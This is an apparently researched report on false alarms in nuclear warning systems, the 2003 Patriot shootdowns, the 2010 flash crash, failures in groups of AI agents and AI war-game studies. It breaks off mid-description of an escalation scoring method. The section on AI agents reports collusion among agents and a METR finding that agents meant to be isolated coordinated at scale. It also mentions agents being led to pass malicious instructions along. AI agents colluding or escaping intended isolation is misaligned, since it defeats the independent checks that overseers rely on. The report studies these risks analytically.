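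History sets only a loose upper limit on the yearly chance of accidental nuclear use. At least two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and none has used one by accident. If the chance had been just under 4 per cent each year, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of no accidental use over the whole period. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 also fits the record easily. Nearly all of that record comes from forces without machine learning.

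## The record of false alarms in nuclear warning systems

Nuclear forces without machine learning have produced many false alarms. Historians know most about the American ones, because Congress investigated a run of them in 1979 and 1980 and the government has since released many of the papers. These incidents show what kinds of error warning centres have had to catch and how easily or narrowly they caught them. They cannot show how a machine-learning model would have behaved, because the computers of that time followed written rules.

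### How often the warnings came

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare what they see on their screens. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces take their first steps to survive an attack. A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

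In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences, for harmless events or changes to the sensors, and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Over the eighteen months, the conferences about possible threats averaged roughly two a week. Infrared satellites accounted for much of the work, because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a burning rocket motor. Making the detectors less sensitive might cause them to miss a real launch.

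Faults in computers and communications equipment also produced false information. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. The list in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) has five. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

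| Date | Trigger | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a missile launch | Interpretation of a real object |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computers | Inside the warning centre |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union launched four missiles in training, and the possible impact area of one included part of North America | Prediction from a real launch |
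| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false numbers into messages to other command posts | Communications equipment |
| 6 June 1980 (GAO only) | The same fault, during a test | Communications equipment |

The fifth entry is probably a mistake. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, says that officers kept the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference. No missile attack conference had ever taken place as of October 1980.

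Even a modest error left officials little time. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at four in the morning about the supposed launch of 3 October, which seemed to have come from a submarine off Oregon. He wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). That autumn he argued against a new option in the war plan to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. In his memo, published by the National Security Archive (2019), he called the warning systems "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack.

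### Two alarms and a crash around the early radars

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar had entered service four days earlier. Its beam had bounced off the rising moon, and the echo returned after 2.6 seconds (*Time*, *Reaching for the Moon*). A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. Thule had sent many more pulses by the time the moon's echo arrived, so the equipment matched the echo to a recent pulse and placed the object a few thousand miles away instead of 240,000.

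The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. It had also planned tracking radars for Thule, partly to reduce false alarms, but left them out of the first phase for lack of money. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radar network, dates the start of work on the first of these radars to October 1960, the month of the alarm. Time, describing a television re-creation of the alarm, reported that the computers could find no launch point or points of impact for the objects, so NORAD's commander judged that there was no attack. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was also in New York that week for a United Nations meeting.

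Two years later, on the last morning of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida near Tampa. Scott Sagan reconstructed the case in *The Limits of Safety*. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they took the combination for an attack. Other radars that should have covered the same area were out of action. The office that normally told Moorestown about passing satellites had other work because of the crisis, so that safeguard was missing. NORAD learned that the warning was false only when the predicted time of impact passed and nothing exploded.

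The third case produced no alarm, but it could have produced a very convincing one. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near Thule so that if the radar station there went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. The station sent its data by two routes, a submarine cable and a radio link, and sensors called bomb alarms would report a nuclear explosion there. On 21 January 1968, the B-52 on this duty caught fire while carrying four hydrogen bombs. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the air base. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

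Sagan asked what NORAD would have seen if the bomber had hit the radar station. The station's links would have gone dead and the bomber would not have answered. If the conventional explosives had also set off a nuclear explosion, which engineers could not then completely rule out, the bomb alarm would have reported it. All the checks would have indicated a Soviet attack, and this was avoided only because the bomber happened to come down elsewhere. The cause would have been the bomber that the Air Force had put there to prevent such a mistake, a common-cause failure that would not have appeared in any diagram of the communications links.

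### An exercise that looked like an attack

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles) falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives a similar account. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output passed into the live display. Investigators never found out how. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that the tests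 could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

NORAD had no barrier between testing and live operation. It had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO. A check with the sensors, which were not detecting any missiles, ended the alarm. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that officials took six minutes to dismiss the warning. NORAD officers later told Hart that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. The Union of Concerned Scientists says relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, so people were readier to doubt the screens.

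Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, gives a more frightening version in his memoirs. In it, Odom wakes Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. with news of 250 missiles and then 2,200, and the all-clear comes a minute before Brzezinski would have telephoned the president. That time does not match the November alarm, which came at about 8:50 a.m. in Colorado. Gates may have combined the November alarm with another incident, such as the call that Odom received in October.

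Machine learning would probably have made the November alarm more convincing. Engineers had written the simulation to resemble a Soviet attack, so a model trained on similar simulations would have reported a close match. Checking where the data came from would have been more useful than checking what they looked like. Engineers could give simulated data a label that no later program can remove, or have software compare the warning with the raw signals at each radar. Software could make that comparison faster than officers on the telephone, but it would catch the error only if the simulation had not also entered the path that carried the raw signals.

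### The chip that turned zeros into twos

NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the false alarms. On 28 May, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody reacted. On 3 June, at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time, it showed two missiles and soon afterwards 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles,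 and later 220 that had supposedly landed.

The mistake was not visible at NORAD. Its own screen received data by another route and never showed a false missile, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to others. Officers at the Strategic Air Command had to telephone NORAD to learn that it had detected nothing.

Hart and Goldwater explain why people recognised the error quickly. The satellites and some of the radars sent data directly to all four command posts, and those feeds showed no missiles. The numbers on the screens followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. But the response was hard to stop even after everyone had concluded that the data were false. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference to close the incident formally and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the Pacific Command's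 procedures, such a conference was a signal for its airborne command post to take off, and the aircraft did so even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

Engineers then installed software to catch the error if it came back. On 6 June NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, once more using the system that the country relied on for warning. False warnings again reached the other command posts. The new software failed to stop them, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

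NORAD eventually adopted simple remedies. It stopped using attack warnings to test its communication lines, added error-detecting codes, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a NORAD talking paper, lists another change: the Strategic Air Command would not prepare its bombers until NORAD had expressed confidence in a warning or direct sensor data supported it. This made a response to a false alarm less likely but used up time that crews would need to escape a real attack. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

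Machine learning could have helped or done harm in June 1980, depending on where it was installed. In NORAD's analysis computers it would have missed the error, because the faulty chip came after them in the chain. At the Strategic Air Command, a model that compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor feeds would probably have flagged the problem within seconds, although a few lines of ordinary code could make the same comparison. A language model that summarised the situation for senior officers might have done harm by reducing contradictory screens to one plausible paragraph. This would have hidden the contradiction, which was one of the best signs that the data were false.

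### Sunlight on clouds

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow on 26 September 1983, when its computers reported an American missile launch and then four more. The system rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Petrov said a detection had to pass nearly thirty levels of checks before it reached him.

The Soviet satellites observed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out against the dark of space. That night the sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like rocket exhaust. Every level of checks apparently used the satellites' data, so none could supply independent evidence. Ground radars could provide it, but only after any missiles had come over their horizon.

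Petrov reported that the alarm was false before the radars could confirm it. He did not trust the new system, and he thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He told the BBC thirty years later that he had put the odds of the alarm being real at about even. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for the radars, so it is not certain that his decision prevented a war. But it kept a false warning from going up the chain of command less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

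Deep learning models are best at sorting patterns like these, so one might well have caught this error if its training data had included enough examples of sunlight on high clouds. But the satellites had not been on duty for long and the alignment was unusual, so the data might have contained nothing like it. The model would then probably have missed the error and might have assigned a high probability to an attack. The figure of 99.9 per cent in 1960 had the same weakness. A confidence score measures how well a signal fits the causes that the designers or the training data covered, and neither the moon nor this cloud was among them.

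Petrov's best reason to doubt the alarm was strategic, and an infrared classifier would not have factored it in. A larger system that also used political intelligence could have, but that information might have made the alarm more believable, because Soviet intelligence agencies were looking for signs of an American attack at the time.

### A computer model of Soviet fears

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer model to judge whether the United States was gaining enough of an advantage to strike first. Its name, VRYAN, came from the Russian words for a sudden nuclear missile attack. The fullest public description is in a 1990 review, released in 2015, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House. The model combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a score for Soviet strength, measured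 against an American score fixed at 100. Soviet analysts considered a score of about 60 safe and one below 40 dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

The people who chose what the model would count, and how much weight to give it, already feared a surprise attack. The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for preparations, such as lights on late in government ministries or blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues reported such signs even when they did not believe in the threat, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence. It is unclear how much of this material entered the model's calculations, but the model and the reports could easily appear to confirm each other because both were based on the same suspicion.

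This could have happened without any malfunction in VRYAN. Unlike in the other cases, the error, if there was one, lay in the question and the choice of data, so better sensors or more reliable computers would not have removed it. Machine learning would not necessarily remove it either. A model can learn its own weights only from past cases labeled with the right answers, and there were no past nuclear attacks to learn from. Analysts would have had to label the examples themselves, and the model would have reflected the same fears, which would have been harder to find than in a list of written weights.

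Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The advisory board took the fear seriously. The National Security Archive has published an interview in which Marshal Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, describes NATO's Europe-wide exercises as "the most dangerous". An article in History News Network takes the sceptical side, citing an American intelligence estimate from 1984. The estimate concluded that Moscow could not have been expecting an attack, because the Soviet Union put only selected air units on higher alert during the NATO exercise of November 1983. Neither side has shown that VRYAN's score changed a military decision. But if leaders had believed the score, an alarm like Petrov's would have seemed more credible to them.

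### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater firmly denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They attributed the failure to the electronics, not the people. They considered sending crews to their bombers a sensible precaution, and said senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before an attack. Brown assured Carter that there was no chance of an irreversible step. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven calls the claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated and stresses that no missile attack conference had ever met.

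Four threat assessment conferences without escalation are compatible with a very dangerous system. If every such conference had a one in three chance of leading to a missile attack conference, the chance that none of four would do so would still be (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent. The officers' behaviour is better evidence. In June 1980 they doubted the data within minutes, and for good reasons. In March 1980 they were dealing with a real launch, and that conference also ended without incident. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

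The Arms Control Association takes the opposite view, that the world was lucky. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis but did not explain how. Sagan argues that if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation, officers would have had more reason to believe it and might have sent the bombers into the air. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, thought the option to launch under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

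Both sides can cite strong cases. The safeguards deserve most of the credit for resolving the June 1980 alarm, when several command posts could see the original sensor data and the false data were absurd. They also deserve much of the credit in November 1979, although those data were realistic and calm relations helped. At Moorestown in 1962 the safeguards did not work in time, and at Thule in 1968 the outcome depended on where an aircraft fell. Petrov's case is between the two. Human review was a safeguard, but the procedure did not ensure that the reviewer would doubt a system that reported the highest reliability.

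In the false alarms that ended most safely, people could look at evidence that the faulty part had not affected. Software that merges all the feeds before anyone sees them could remove access to such evidence, even if it made fewer errors than the old equipment.

Frequent false alarms can also change how people respond to them. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained after November 1979 of "complacency" about handling them. Brown, by contrast, was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real warning. There was some confusion on 3 June even after everyone had agreed that the warning was false, so Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An adversary could try to create that situation deliberately.

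These cases are a small and uneven sample. The alarm of 28 May 1980 did not become public for about three decades. The National Security Archive says that if significant incidents occurred between the Cuban missile crisis and 1979, historians have yet to learn of them. Much less is public about Soviet alarms, and China has released no comparable record.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010 launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for nearly an hour. Underground control centres normally take turns to communicate with the missiles, so that if one centre fails another can take over. A computer in one centre began to transmit out of turn and disrupted the signals of the others. The backup failed because all the centres shared one communications network. The crews regained contact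 after isolating the faulty computer. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly installed circuit card and said an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles.

This was a failure of the "always" requirement, not a false warning. While it lasted, the crews could not tell what was happening to the missiles, and Blair later wrote that officials had considered hackers a possible cause. He also described a weakness the Pentagon found in the 1990s that might have let outsiders take over a naval transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures as a result. There is no public evidence that an attacker got in in either case.

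No known false alarm has turned out to be deliberate, but investigators might struggle to recognise one that was, because a fault may disappear before they can study it. In July 1980 Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests. Nothing suggests sabotage in that case, but a planted fault that stopped before engineers examined the equipment would have given the same test result.

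## Accidents among interacting automated systems outside nuclear forces

In most of the nuclear false alarms, officers had time to check a warning against another source of information. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of Patriot batteries, the US Army's ground-based missile defences, had only about a minute and very little other information to check. They shot down two allied aircraft. In 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and caused American share prices to plunge within minutes. Neither accident depended on machine learning. Newer evidence, most of it from 2026, comes from groups of AI agents built on language models.

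### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and its interceptor missiles can destroy those classified as threats. In Iraq, the batteries' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, judged that the batteries did their main job well. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one.

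In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait was misidentified on a Patriot crew's screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, traces how each safeguard failed. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault, most likely caused by a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying with a broken transponder,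 but the airmen could follow them only if they knew it was broken.

Coalition aircraft also identified themselves with simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain. It also deprived the crew of the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. One late shipment may therefore have weakened two seemingly separate safeguards, a small common-cause failure. However, the codes might not have saved the aircraft if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

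The crew's judgement was the last safeguard, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms. This training came close to teaching automation bias, which is usually thought of as an operator's lapse. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures.

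On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board's summary says that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board adds that the battery had looked like an enemy one. This mutual misidentification was a very short version, within one force, of the feedback that theorists fear between rivals.

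The Defense Science Board stressed that even a very low error rate could cause such accidents. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over 30 days, and some 60 Patriot units were in the field, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, for example, an error rate of one in a million would produce two misclassifications. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly sorties outnumbered ballistic missile engagements by more than 4,000 to one. The imbalance is even greater in nuclear early warning, where every alarm so far has been false.

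The board's findings also suggest that connections between systems can make them safer. It found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis air-defence ships could not reliably share data or work out when they were tracking the same object, so a battery could be "very much alone". The crew that shot down the Tornado needed more connections, because another unit's data might have contradicted their own. The tight coupling that contributed to the shootdown was between the classification of the aircraft and the decision to fire a minute later. A system that merges data from many sensors could have helped the crew if it had preserved the contradiction instead of averaging it away.

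The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted a proper repair of the encrypted identification system. Many exercises had already shown that the system performed poorly, and the board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. However, the full report is classified, and the board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

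A nuclear warning centre is better protected against error than a lone Patriot battery, because it receives data from different kinds of sensor and its officers cannot fire anything on their own authority. The equivalent of a Patriot misclassification would be a false warning that reaches a leader. The British inquiry's findings on training still apply, because officers who have learned to trust their software under time pressure will pass on its errors.

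### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The Patriot shootdowns mostly ran in one direction, from a wrong classification to a missile launch. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs changed the data on which other programs acted, and the effects fed back to the programs that had caused them. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the crash.

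Prices were already falling that day. At 2.32 p.m. an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The sale was meant to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio against further losses. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how fast that made it sell.

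Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and try not to hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, and the selling program sold more as volume rose. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If resales among the fast traders raised the volume to 20,000, it would sell 1,800, even though no more buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

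In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading. They traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. By then the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion. According to passages from the regulators' timeline in *The Flash Crash*, a journal article about the episode, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained at 2:45:28, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

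At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts traded, stopped the market for five seconds. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices steadied. According to testimony by CME Group, the company that owns the exchange, the contract rose by more than 40 points, to 1,097, in the next three minutes. The selling program kept selling while prices recovered, but the pause had given buyers time to come back.

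The pause covered only the futures market. Many individual shares kept falling after futures began to recover, because their usual buyers had withdrawn. A few traded for as little as a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Participants and economists disputed how much blame the selling program deserved. CME Group (2010) objected that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume in E-minis and less than 9 per cent of the volume while it was running. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had traded much as they did on earlier days. These findings are compatible with a crash that arose from interaction, which does not require any participant to behave unusually. In that case, testing each program on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong.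 The findings also make it hard to say which change would have prevented the crash, and the regulators could not rerun the afternoon without the selling program.

A British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, was also deliberately manipulating the market that day. In November 2016 he settled a case with the CFTC in which, according to Mondaq, he admitted "spoofing" the E-mini market on 6 May 2010. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misjudge how much people want to buy or sell. Specialists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. His admission came six years after an event that lasted minutes. Military investigators might take as long to distinguish an adversary's false signals from the ordinary reactions of their own machines, and a leader could not wait that long to decide how to respond.

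### The idea of a flash war

Paul Scharre and other analysts have extended the comparison to a "flash war", in which rivals' automated systems react to one another and escalate a confrontation faster than commanders can intervene. No flash war is known to have occurred. The crash supports part of the idea, because it showed that programs with ordinary goals can produce an outcome that none of their owners wanted. But the recovery from it depended heavily on institutions that rival armed forces do not have.

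The exchange could stop trading because every participant used its computers. The pause applied to everyone, so nobody had to worry that a competitor would keep trading in that market. No third party can pause the systems of two hostile militaries. Either government could pause its own, but it would have to trust the other not to take advantage, which would be hardest for a government that expected to lose its missiles on the ground. Leaders could telephone each other, but a call takes much longer than five seconds and cannot compel the other side to stop.

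Exchanges could also cancel trades afterwards, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. Militaries can reverse some earlier steps, such as starting bomber engines or moving submarines. A flash war might therefore still be stoppable while it consisted of alerts and movements, but even an alert that one side can easily undo may already have caused the other to do something irreversible.

The five-second pause was enough partly because buyers could judge for themselves what the contracts were worth. In a military crisis, a pause would be useful if leaders could use it to examine evidence from outside the loop of interacting systems, such as the original sensor data. It would help much less if all their information came from systems reacting to the same events.

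In other ways the analogy is too pessimistic about nuclear forces. The trading programs could buy and sell without anyone's approval, whereas nuclear states say that people will decide on launches. Aircraft and submarines also take minutes or hours to move, so physical forces cannot react to each other as quickly as trading programs can. A fast feedback loop between nuclear rivals would more likely run through sensors, assessments and alert levels, and leave a leader misinformed. Shanahan similarly warns that automation bias and time pressure could create tightly coupled feedback loops that distort what decision-makers see.

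The comparison fits conventional weapons better. A Patriot battery could fire in self-defence within about a minute, under rules its commanders had approved in advance. If two rivals gave such authority to systems facing each other, a few mistaken shots could start a crisis before either government had decided anything. During that crisis, a false nuclear warning would be much easier to believe.

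### Groups of AI agents

Trading programs and missile batteries act on narrow kinds of data. AI agents can also send one another reports, plans and requests in ordinary language, which gives one agent's mistake more ways to affect another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, classifies failures among agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other while pursuing them. In collusion, agents cooperate when the people relying on them need them not to. The Patriot shootdowns look like miscoordination, and a flash war would be a conflict.

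The classification also includes seven conditions that make these failures more likely, summarised in *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets. Several have counterparts in the earlier cases. The Patriot crew lacked information that headquarters had, which is an information asymmetry. The loop between selling and resale in 2010 was a destabilising dynamic. A government that cannot convince its rival that it will respect a pause has a commitment problem. A fourth condition, multi-agent security, covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit because there are several agents, for instance by getting one to pass malicious instructions to the next. The other three are effects that spread through a network of agents, selection pressures that favour some kinds of agent over others, and emergent agency, in which a group shows goals or abilities that no member has alone.

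Such a list helps designers look for problems but does not show how common they are. Researchers have started to study records of groups of agents that failed. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes one of the first large collections, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which contains more than 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks for running such groups. According to its summary, the 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better underlying models would not be enough to eliminate all these failures.

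*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which several language models worked on a problem together. The groups' inability to repair errors, verify answers and reach agreement explained more of the failure than isolated first mistakes did. Runs with seven agents had a disproportionate share of cases in which the group failed to recover, and of contributions that added little. This matters to planners who hope to make an assessment safer by adding more AI reviewers, because reviewers help only if they catch the error and the group acts on their findings.

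A smaller study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), traced errors step by step through 95 failed runs. It found a median of five recorded steps between when an error entered and when it became visible. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and the group then acted on it. In 26 of the runs, a second, independent fault also contributed, which is consistent with Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

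How long an error took to surface depended on its type. In one set of records, invented facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after 8.5. The second figure comes from only ten cases, but a misread observation is the closer parallel to a warning system that misinterprets a sensor. The same study found that about 90 per cent of the failed runs by one system, Magentic-One, contained evidence against the error that the agents never used. In June 1980, by contrast, American officers recognised a false warning because they noticed that their screens disagreed.

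None of these collections gives a failure rate that could apply to nuclear forces. The two 2026 studies of failed runs left out successful ones, so they show how errors spread once a group has gone wrong but not how often this happens. The tasks were also unlike military warning, so the results are more relevant to the intelligence and planning work around it.

They do suggest what to test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work together, says that more reliable individual agents will start fewer chains of error. It also warns that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them less able to correct one another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) says that safety tests of single agents cannot predict the risks that arise from interaction. That is true almost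 by definition of risks that are absent when an agent works alone, but it means a government would have to test its agents together, in the arrangement it meant to use. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever it replaced one of them, and it could not run such tests on a rival's forces.

Even a test of the whole group may rest on a wrong assumption about which agents can influence each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had coordinated on a large scale. If agents used as independent checks can influence one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears to be, as with two alarms that have a common cause. Shanahan argues that it will be far harder to enforce prohibitions on advanced AI than to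 direct it towards specific tasks. Keeping agents isolated means enforcing a prohibition, so a warning centre would need to verify their isolation continuously instead of relying on the original design.

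## War games and crisis simulations

A government cannot test its forces together with a rival's before a crisis, but war games are a partial substitute. Players take the roles of leaders or commanders in an invented crisis, and a referee or a computer works out the results of their moves. The players are usually people, but since 2023 researchers have also had language models play against copies of themselves, against other models, or in the same scenario as human experts.

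The theory of feedback between rivals needs evidence on how players respond to each other's moves, and the games provide it. But their results depend heavily on the rules, and in several of the best-known games the rules favour escalation.

### People in command of automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak et al., 2020), a RAND report, describes a war game set in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous weapons and vehicles. The players changed how much freedom they gave their machines to signal resolve. The speed of the machines also led to unintended escalation.

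Deterrence has traditionally depended on people understanding other people. DefenceTalk's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* summarises the RAND findings and says that automation adds more ways for this understanding to fail. Commanders have to predict how their own machines and the rival's will behave, and the machines have to interpret human signals and each other's behaviour. The RAND game was exploratory and concerned conventional conflict, so it shows that unintended escalation can happen in such a setting but not how often.

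*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports a more controlled test than RAND's. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial that varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools much as they would have done anyway. This is compatible with RAND's result, because CSIS varied the rival's AI capability, while the escalation in RAND's game came from the machines' actions.

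Players seem to react more strongly to weaknesses in the command system itself. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes a war game with 580 players. Some had a secret means of hacking the enemy's NC3, and some learned that their own was vulnerable. Confidence in a hacking tool was more dangerous than fear of being hacked, because it encouraged aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. The fear did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons, but players whose NC3 was vulnerable became more interested in delegating launch authority in advance or automating it. If real leaders reacted the same way, discovering that an adversary could tamper with their AI might lead them to automate more, which would make the force more tightly coupled.

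### One model in charge of eight nations

The starting point for research on language models in this field is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, the same model played all eight invented nations. The paper tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output.

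Each model played ten runs in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. A run lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences for everyone.

To measure escalation, Rivera and colleagues weighted each action by severity and added up the weights. A de-escalating action counted −2, a non-violent escalation 12, a violent one 28 and a nuclear one 60.

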